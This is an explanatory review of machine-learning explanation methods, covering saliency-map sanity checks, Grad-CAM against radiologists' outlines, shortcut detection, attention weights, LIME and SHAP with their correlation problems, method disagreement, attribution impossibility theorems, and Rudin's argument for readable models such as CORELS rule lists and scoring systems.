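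They therefore designed tasks in which the two should differ. In one, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. Guided backpropagation also passed a test in which digits appeared alongside a rectangle or a circle, and the network had to name either the digit or the shape.

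This disproves the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation never depends on what the model has learned. The evidence is example maps rather than statistics, although the viewer at least knew which object mattered in these examples. The finding is less reassuring for someone using the method on ordinary images. The two bone X-ray maps may have matched because the method is insensitive or because the X-rays contain only one object, but in either case neither map shows anything about what the trained network learned.

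In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the tests measure similarity between maps. SSIM depends partly on how well the values in two maps correlate. Random noise doesn't correlate with anything, so a method that outputs noise appears extremely sensitive to the model. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they passed. Grad-CAM passed the original tests even though, on Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

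Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only some layers are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers with their trained weights until near the end. When they randomised the upper part of the VGG-16 network, the maps still left out the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course. This is correct, because later layers cannot respond to the lake if the lower layers do not. Binder and colleagues also prove that regions with strong activity in the trained layers will probably continue to dominate the score. If one region's activations are at least ten times as large as those of another region of equal size, their formula gives a chance of at most about 3% that random weights reverse the order. Some networks also have "skip connections" that copy values past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely alter the output.

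These points explain why maps stay similar after the first few steps, but they explain less about the last step, when no trained weights remain. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even then.

Binder and colleagues began from a conflict between tests. In a removal test, they blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs without retraining the network. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that several of them had helped to invent. Hooker and colleagues, who did retrain, found guided backpropagation worse than removing pixels at random, so removal tests cannot settle the conflict. Binder and colleagues are more persuasive when they advise researchers to use randomisation to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

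Test results depend on the model as well as the method, so a general list of good and bad methods is less useful than it might seem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three networks that find objects in photographs, using 15 images, and scored the changes in each map by eye. All four methods got 7 points on one network, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on another. On the third, Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation got only 1. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLU units, so the extra rule of guided backpropagation never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient.

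### How researchers use the tests now

Researchers still run the 2018 tests, but several papers from 2026 treat them much as Binder and colleagues recommended. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise treats them as a minimum requirement. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the step-by-step weight test but leaves out SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms and uses the test as one of several diagnostics. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, the maps from before and after randomising the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Dembinsky and colleagues' review includes bottom-up randomisation, which Binder and colleagues thought more promising, in its list of variants.

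*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. After complete randomisation, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 means the same pattern. By that measure the map barely changed, so the method fails badly. But the tenth of the image that the new map ranked highest overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values get a high cosine similarity almost automatically.

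A heat map that looks like an edge detector's output can still depend on the model's weights. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble edge drawings, but they changed greatly when the weights were made random. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, the areas marked before and after had an overlap of only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers can also check a heat map by comparing it with where a doctor sees the disease. Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on models trained with CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The training labels gave the conditions shown in each image but not their locations.

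Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and support devices. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how closely experts agree. Saporta and colleagues then scored the heat maps and the second group's outlines against those of the first two radiologists. They measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, which is how often the single most important point fell inside the first radiologists' outline. A heat map could score a hit with very little overlap, as in one X-ray showing fluid, where the overlap was 0.078.

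Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its average overlap was about a quarter worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hits. Grad-CAM had most trouble with findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. It beat the radiologists on overlap for two conditions, including by 56.1% for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. It did not significantly beat them on hits for any condition.

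The comparison covered only images in which the model had correctly detected the finding, so poor diagnosis does not explain the gap. The model scored 0.969, where 1 is perfect, at separating images with support devices from images without them, but the heat map's peak fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the error comes from the model or the map. A faithful map marks what the model used, which may not be where radiologists mark the disease. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cite a network that sometimes relied on the small "L" and "R" labels on X-rays to detect pneumonia. In those cases, a perfect explanation would mark the label and score zero for overlap with the lung. A model may also need to detect only part of a large finding, while the radiologists outline all of it.

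Wienholt and colleagues' own model provides some evidence about whether misses come from the explanation method or from the model being explained. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each separately and averages the scores, so each square's exact contribution to the total is known. Apart from optional smoothing, its maps show these contributions directly. Their hit rate on the same set of X-rays was 0.485, against 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a conventional network that diagnosed about equally well. About half of the peaks in the model's own maps still fell outside the radiologists' outlines. Those misses must come from what the model relied on or from the coarseness of the squares, not from a misleading explanation method. Some of Grad-CAM's misses probably have the same causes, though the two networks differ and may rely on different things.

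*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives more reason to doubt Grad-CAM itself. It compared two networks that identified defects in wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Both were about 90% accurate, but their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted even the same quarter of the wafer. That disagreement alone proves little, because equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence. The stronger reason for doubt is that one network's maps highlighted much the same region for most kinds of defect, largely regardless of the image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that using a bigger network does not reliably help either.

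### Finding shortcuts

Defenders of heat maps often point to cases in which a map exposed a shortcut, an accidental clue that a model used instead of the object. In a well-known example from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and co-authors examined a classifier that recognised horses. Its heat maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. The researchers then confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

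Training a model on images with a planted shortcut lets researchers count how often a heat map highlights that shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on images that contain an artificial marker. On test images with the marker, the peak of the plain gradient map fell on it 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's peak did so every time. On images without the marker, Grad-CAM's peak still fell where the marker would have been 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. The textbook treats this as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the model still depended on that spot.

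An engineer who had never heard of the marker would see only a bright patch over ordinary background. Nothing in the picture would suggest that the model was sensitive to a missing mark. The textbook warns that such tools work "only if you know to check".

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and co-authors trained models that verifiably relied on planted clues and tested whether explanations would reveal a clue to someone who did not already know about it. The methods they tested, including heat maps, were ineffective, especially when the clue was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Heat maps also gave false alarms, indicating that a model depended on a clue when it did not.

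The successes and failures are compatible. A tag sits in one spot and looks out of place, so people notice when a map highlights it. Blur covers the whole background, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show which property of it mattered. A heat map is therefore a reasonable way to follow up a suspicion about a particular object if someone then changes the object and checks the output, but a clean-looking map is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

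### Attention weights in text models

Researchers working on text had a similar dispute about attention weights, which are numbers inside many language models that determine how much information the model takes from each word at a given step. Because the weights for a step add up to 1, a sentence coloured according to them is easy to read as a heat map.

Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed substantially different attention weights that left a model's predictions essentially unchanged, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* recounts. If most of the weight can move from "terrible" to "the" without changing the model's verdict on a film review, the original weights are at best one of several possible explanations of that verdict. One reason is that earlier steps in the model mix information between words, so the numbers representing "the" may already reflect the word "terrible".

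Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what an explanation has to do. The alternative weights refute the claim that attention gives the only possible explanation of a prediction, but not the weaker claim that the original weights helped produce it, just as a loan applicant's high savings don't show that the bank ignored the applicant's high income.

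Attention has since become central to image models too. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews attempts to adapt Grad-CAM to transformers, which are built around attention. Several of these methods apply gradients directly to attention weights but are still called Grad-CAM, and many papers do not specify which internal numbers they used. Readers nevertheless take the maps as evidence that the model focused on the right part of the image. In the wafer study, maps made from attention weights followed the defects better than Grad-CAM did, but the transformer that produced them scored roughly 10 percentage points lower than the other two networks at classifying the defects. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* suggests that these maps may be "merely prettier".

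## Do scores for each input show what drove a decision?

A heat map scores thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. A credit model may have only 20 or 50 named features, so an attribution can be a short list such as "income +2, missed payments −1.5". LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known ways to produce such a list, can work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

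Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated model may behave simply close to a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME fits a small linear model to that stretch:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
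2. Make many variants of the case by leaving out random parts.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, larger for those closer to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few parts to these outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

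The sum runs over the variants z. f(z) is the original model's output, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of words or patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer could respond by removing the headers and retraining the classifier.

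The LIME paper also describes cases the method cannot handle. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model is highly non-linear even near the input being explained, no linear model will fit it well there. The paper suggests measuring how closely the simple model matches the original on the variants and showing the user the result. This would detect a bad fit, but not whether the chosen neighbourhood was the right size for the user's question.

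### SHAP: dividing an output among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. The features are the members, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

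- φᵢ is the score of feature i, and n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of features in S, and "!" means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.
- v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that expectation on learning feature i as well.

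The applicant's features can be revealed one at a time, in many possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of these orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change, over all these orders, when feature i is revealed.

This averaging gives credit to both features when an applicant has high income and high savings and the bank approves anyone with either, whereas removing one feature at a time made both look irrelevant. If an approval counts as 1, and half of all applicants have high income and, independently, half have high savings, the average output is 0.75. For an applicant with both, whichever feature comes first raises the expectation to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each scores (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.

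Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the scores and the average output sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also reported user studies in which SHAP agreed better with human intuition, but this is evidence only that people find the scores plausible.

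The proof determines how to divide v among the features, but not how to calculate v. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill in values for the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee defined v using values that are likely given the known features. Because these are hard to compute, their software approximated them by treating the features as independent. The two methods can give different scores for the same applicant and model.

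### An unused feature can get credit

Suppose a bank's data include income and rent, but its model computes 2 × income and ignores rent. Both features are on a standard scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They are linearly related with a correlation of 0.8, so people whose rent is 1 have an average income of 0.8. For an applicant whose income and rent are both 1, the model's output is 2.

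| Known features | Expected output if missing values are drawn independently | Expected output if missing values are drawn to fit the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Rent | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Someone who knows only the applicant's rent can predict an above-average income, and therefore an output of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

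With independent draws, learning the income adds 2 in either order and learning the rent adds nothing, so the scores are 2 for income and 0 for rent. With conditional draws, income adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 1.2. Rent adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.8. Rent therefore gets 40% of the credit, although the model never uses it.

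The arithmetic is correct in both columns. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the independent version measures how the output would change if someone forced a feature to a different value, while the conditional version measures how the expected output changes when someone observes the feature's value. The two versions give the same result only if the features are independent of one another.

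### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for independent draws because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. They say that finding an input's effect therefore means setting that input by hand and leaving the others as they usually are. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and the definition it approximated was wrong, and they warn researchers against "improving" SHAP by making it conditional.

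Like the damaged photographs in removal tests, independent draws can be unrealistic. They can pair a very low income with a very high rent, a combination that may never occur in the data. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They cite work by Slack and others, who exploited unrealistic draws by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the cases SHAP generates. The resulting scores made the models look fair.

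Conditional SHAP can help someone look for discrimination. A lender might leave race out of a model but include neighbourhood, a proxy for race. Independent SHAP then gives race a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero score. But that nonzero score does not show whether the model uses race itself or only something correlated with it.

A feature's score also depends on which features the analyst lists. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that if a classifier uses one feature and the table contains m equivalent versions of it, the used feature keeps only 1/m of its score. If a bank recorded income in pounds, dollars and euros but its model used only the figure in pounds, that figure's score would fall to a third, while the model's decisions would stay the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits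 of the same model could get different numbers if they listed different features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. They tested how well each explains a particular model, using data from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version's SHAP scores, then changed up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the ranking from the independent scores than when they followed the other ranking.

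This result was close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature with weight w has an independent score of w × (value − average), which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they explain their result. The test illustrates what the independent scores mean, but it is weak evidence that they would help real applicants, who can rarely change one feature and keep the rest fixed.

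For the second purpose, learning about the world, the researchers used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those genes. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than independent scores did, because they also credited genes that the model had not used. That would suit a geneticist choosing what to test next, but not a refused applicant asking which inputs the bank's model used.

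### A simulation by Bank of England staff

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports a larger test of how correlation affects such scores. Cickovic and Serafino, who work at the Bank but wrote in their own name, generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one set and correlated in the other, though mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both sets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

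On each data set, the researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (another method that combines many decision trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average output varies with one feature. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy is lost when a feature's values are shuffled. They repeated the whole process 500 times.

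When features were independent, every method ranked them almost correctly. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, a feature that was truly among the top three dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

This test took its correct order from the weights that generated the data. Cickovic and Serafino did not compare the explanations with what the fitted models computed, although they conclude that the methods obscure the drivers of a model's behaviour. Suppose only income determines default in the data, but the fitted model relies partly on rent because the two are correlated. An explanation that correctly gave rent a high score would do worse on the test. A poor result can therefore come from a bad explanation, a model that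 learned something other than the true process, or both.

Linear regression could help separate the causes. In a linear model, the independent SHAP score depends only on the feature's weight and its distance from the average, so correlation between features does not affect it. With 50,000 rows and weak correlations, regression should also recover the true weights closely unless the data are very noisy. SHAP's ranking should then stay nearly correct. If it did not, the likely causes would be features on different scales, or true weights so close together that tiny errors reorder them. Scoring each explanation against the fitted model would show how much of the fall was due to the explanation methods.

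The simulation still gives strong reason not to read SHAP scores as findings about borrowers or the economy, but it provides much less evidence about whether the scores misreport a bank's model to a refused applicant.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* also judges explanations by the data. It faults SHAP, LIME and several other methods for giving credit to "suppressor variables", which have no statistical association with the outcome. A model can use such a variable to cancel noise in another feature, as a linear model could with the 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' demonstration. A score of zero would then misrepresent the model, so giving the variable credit is correct about the model even though it is a mistake about the data.

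### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered two methods to disagree if the top features were different, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. They did not expect the scores to match, since methods use different scales.

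Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on several kinds of data:

| Data | What they found |
|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 7 features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants |
| News articles, 11 top words each | Most pairs agreed on the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top words |
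| Photographs divided into large patches | LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Some of these conflicts arise because the scores measure different things. In the earlier model, 2 × income, suppose an applicant's income is −1, which is below the average. The gradient is +2 because more income would raise the output. The independent SHAP score is −2 because this applicant's income pulled the output below the average. Both scores are correct. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a loan denial give bankruptcy opposite signs and thought only one could be trusted, but a similar difference in what the scores measured could have produced the opposite signs.

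The results for the defendants and for a set of German credit applicants fit this account. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, consistently agreed. So did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contributions. The strong disagreements among the gradient methods were between the two groups. However, the difference between slopes and contributions doesn't explain every conflict, and a user who sees only two bar charts can't tell which conflicts it does explain.

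Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in the pair, but gradient × input 7.0% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, its theory or how recently it was published. Roughly another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

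The paper also reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five described no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Clinicians who were not troubled

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed conflicting explanations to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The explanations came from a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead when a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, it listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method did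 not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were largely unconcerned as long as the alert was accurate. They would use it as a prompt to examine the patient and form their own view of the cause. One senior doctor could "think of many examples" where different evidence led to the same conclusion, but also said that information out of context could be enough to create doubt. Another preferred the method that "fits with my ground truth".

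All the predictions in the study were correct, so it cannot show whether a conflict between explanations would help a clinician notice a false alarm. The clinicians were also describing in interviews what they would do, with no patient present. Their tolerance is reasonable when they can check the patient directly. A loan officer usually has no comparable check, because nobody knows on the day of the decision whether the applicant will repay.

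### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, one can't safely infer from a positive score that a higher value would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature doesn't matter. Many people make these inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

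The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model responds to small changes in one feature of a particular case, and who sees only that feature's score. It has three conditions:

- The method is "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over some comparison group. It is also "linear", meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP with independent draws and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
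- The comparison group includes cases outside the small range of changes in question.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in any of the suspected ways near the case and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size do.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the score is guaranteed to beat guessing whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature. Let p be the rule's worst-case chance of a correct answer across all models whose output rises with the feature, and q its worst-case chance across all models whose output falls. Then p + q ≤ 1, and tossing a coin already reaches 1, with p = q = 0.5.

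A model that uses only income shows why. Suppose it outputs 2 and 4 for a comparison group of two people with incomes of £20,000 and £50,000, and 5 for an applicant with an income of £30,000. The group's average output is 3, so completeness fixes the score for the applicant's income at 5 − 3 = +2. The model's output could rise or fall between £29,000 and £31,000 without changing this score, because the only output the calculation uses from that range is the one at £30,000.

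This result describes the worst case, and the scores may work better on a bank's actual model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five with tables and three with images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether the output rose or fell and whether it was sensitive to the feature. Then they tried to predict both answers from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

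Part of SHAP's poor result in predicting the direction may come from how the experiment used the scores. It took a score above some threshold to mean that the output rises with the feature. Under this rule, SHAP's score of −2 for the applicant with income −1 would mean that more income hurts, although dividing the score by the income's distance from the average gives the correct slope, −2 / −1 = 2. Integrated Gradients generally did better when its starting point was each feature's minimum rather than its average. This would be expected if the rule is part of the problem, since nobody is below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that people read the scores the same way in published applications. The theorem covers every rule, including the one that divides by the distance from the average.

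The scores can still reveal the slopes of a model known to be linear, and the plain gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes. The proof doesn't cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. The theorem is also consistent with SHAP's definition, because a score can be a correct share of the difference from the average and still be useless for predicting what a change would do.

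Conditional draws would not fix every such problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and cases, even exact Shapley values give zero to a feature relevant to the prediction and credit to an irrelevant one.

### Repairs and what they cost

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting one score per group. In the rent example, a group containing both features scores 2 with either kind of draw, which resolves the dispute. But the applicant no longer learns that only income counted, and a group score could hide an unlawful feature among lawful ones. Groups can also be correlated with each other. Cickovic and Serafino admit that with many features, defining sensible groups can become a research project of its own.

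Conditional SHAP scores reflect how features are related in the data, but they require estimating how the missing features depend on every possible set of known ones. With 50 features there are more than a quadrillion such sets, so software has to approximate. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues needed six hours of computing to prepare the conditional scores. They got similar results in seconds by fitting a model that spread weight across correlated genes and calculating independent scores for it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two current software packages give no confidence intervals with established guarantees for their conditional scores. It provides a method for calculating such intervals for scores that describe a model as a whole.

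Conditional SHAP doesn't make rankings stable either. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if two correlated features have equal effects, then for any model in which one ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other ranks higher. Retraining can then reverse the ranking, whichever version of SHAP the analyst uses.

Causal variants replace the correlation with an assumption about what influences what. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how much the scores depend on that assumption. If living in an expensive city raises both income and rent, the causal scores in the example are 2 and 0. If income and rent influence each other, the scores are 1.2 and 0.8. The data can show the same correlation of 0.8 in both cases, so the analyst needs other information to choose between them. Cickovic and Serafino note that most practical projects have no map of these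 causal relationships.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which would spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so someone would still have to test the explanations against the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and testing it directly on the model. To find out whether a higher reported income would change a refusal, the bank can raise the figure and run the model again. Broader questions take more runs. They calculate that testing whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model's output would take roughly 20,000 runs, given a limit on how sharply the output can change. Such a test would never raise a false alarm and would catch more than 90% of the models that the watermark affects. The bank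 still has to choose realistic changes, since there may be no applicants with the higher income and the same rent. It also has to be willing to run the test, because an applicant who receives only a list of reasons in a refusal notice can't run it themselves.

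## Do models simple enough to read avoid the problem?

A bank could avoid explaining a black box by using a model that needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues for using readable models in decisions such as parole, bail and medical treatment. She thinks they would usually be as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so.

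### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Some post-hoc methods explain a model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it, as LIME does around a single case. Rudin argues that if the imitation always matched the original, a bank could discard the original and use the imitation. Otherwise, the imitation is wrong about some applicants. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among them.

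A model built to imitate another can also match its outputs and still give false reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "predict arrest if the person is black". A judge who took this rule as the original model's reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

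The argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a network with millions of weights. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for a different reason. There are usually several, and the most useful is the one the applicant would find easiest to act on, but the bank doesn't know which one that is.

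### Three rules beside COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, and the company behind it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using the first rule that fits the person.

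| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

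If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

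The list's faults are easy to see too. Its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. A defence lawyer could challenge that rule in court, but can't check whether COMPAS contains a similar one.

This comparison is weak evidence on whether complicated models are necessary, because COMPAS may not be complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The similar error rates suggest that the courts gain no accuracy from the secret formula, but they don't show that either tool is accurate enough to help decide who stays in prison. To support her wider claim, Rudin cites other studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

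### Points and curves

A scoring system is a scorecard that awards whole-number points for a few facts. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced, for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

- two or more prior arrests: 1 point
- a higher number of prior arrests: 1 further point
- prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance: 1 point
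- aged 18 to 24 at release: 1 point
- aged 40 or over at release: −1 point

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 = 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, or 26.9%. The points are the whole calculation, so the reader can work out the effect of any change. A judge can also see that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which has to be considered separately. COMPAS leaves it out as well, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

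An additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and each curve f depends on a single feature x. A loan officer can find an applicant's income on the income curve, read off its contribution, do the same for the other features and add up the results. In the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an algorithm builds these curves by going through the features many times. For each feature in turn, it fits a tiny decision tree, using only that feature, to the remaining errors. The income curve is the sum of all the trees for income.

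Separate curves can't represent every pattern. In the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use added 4 points only when they occurred together. Because neither adds points alone, both curves would have to be flat, so together they would add nothing. An EBM can include terms for chosen pairs of features, shown as coloured grids, but each added pair makes the model harder to read.

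### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. In a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

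The reason Rudin suggests is that a limited amount of data often can't distinguish between many models that are almost equally accurate but work differently. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is awkward for a refused applicant, because two equally accurate scorecards could refuse them for different reasons, each true of its own scorecard. Rudin regards having a choice of models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

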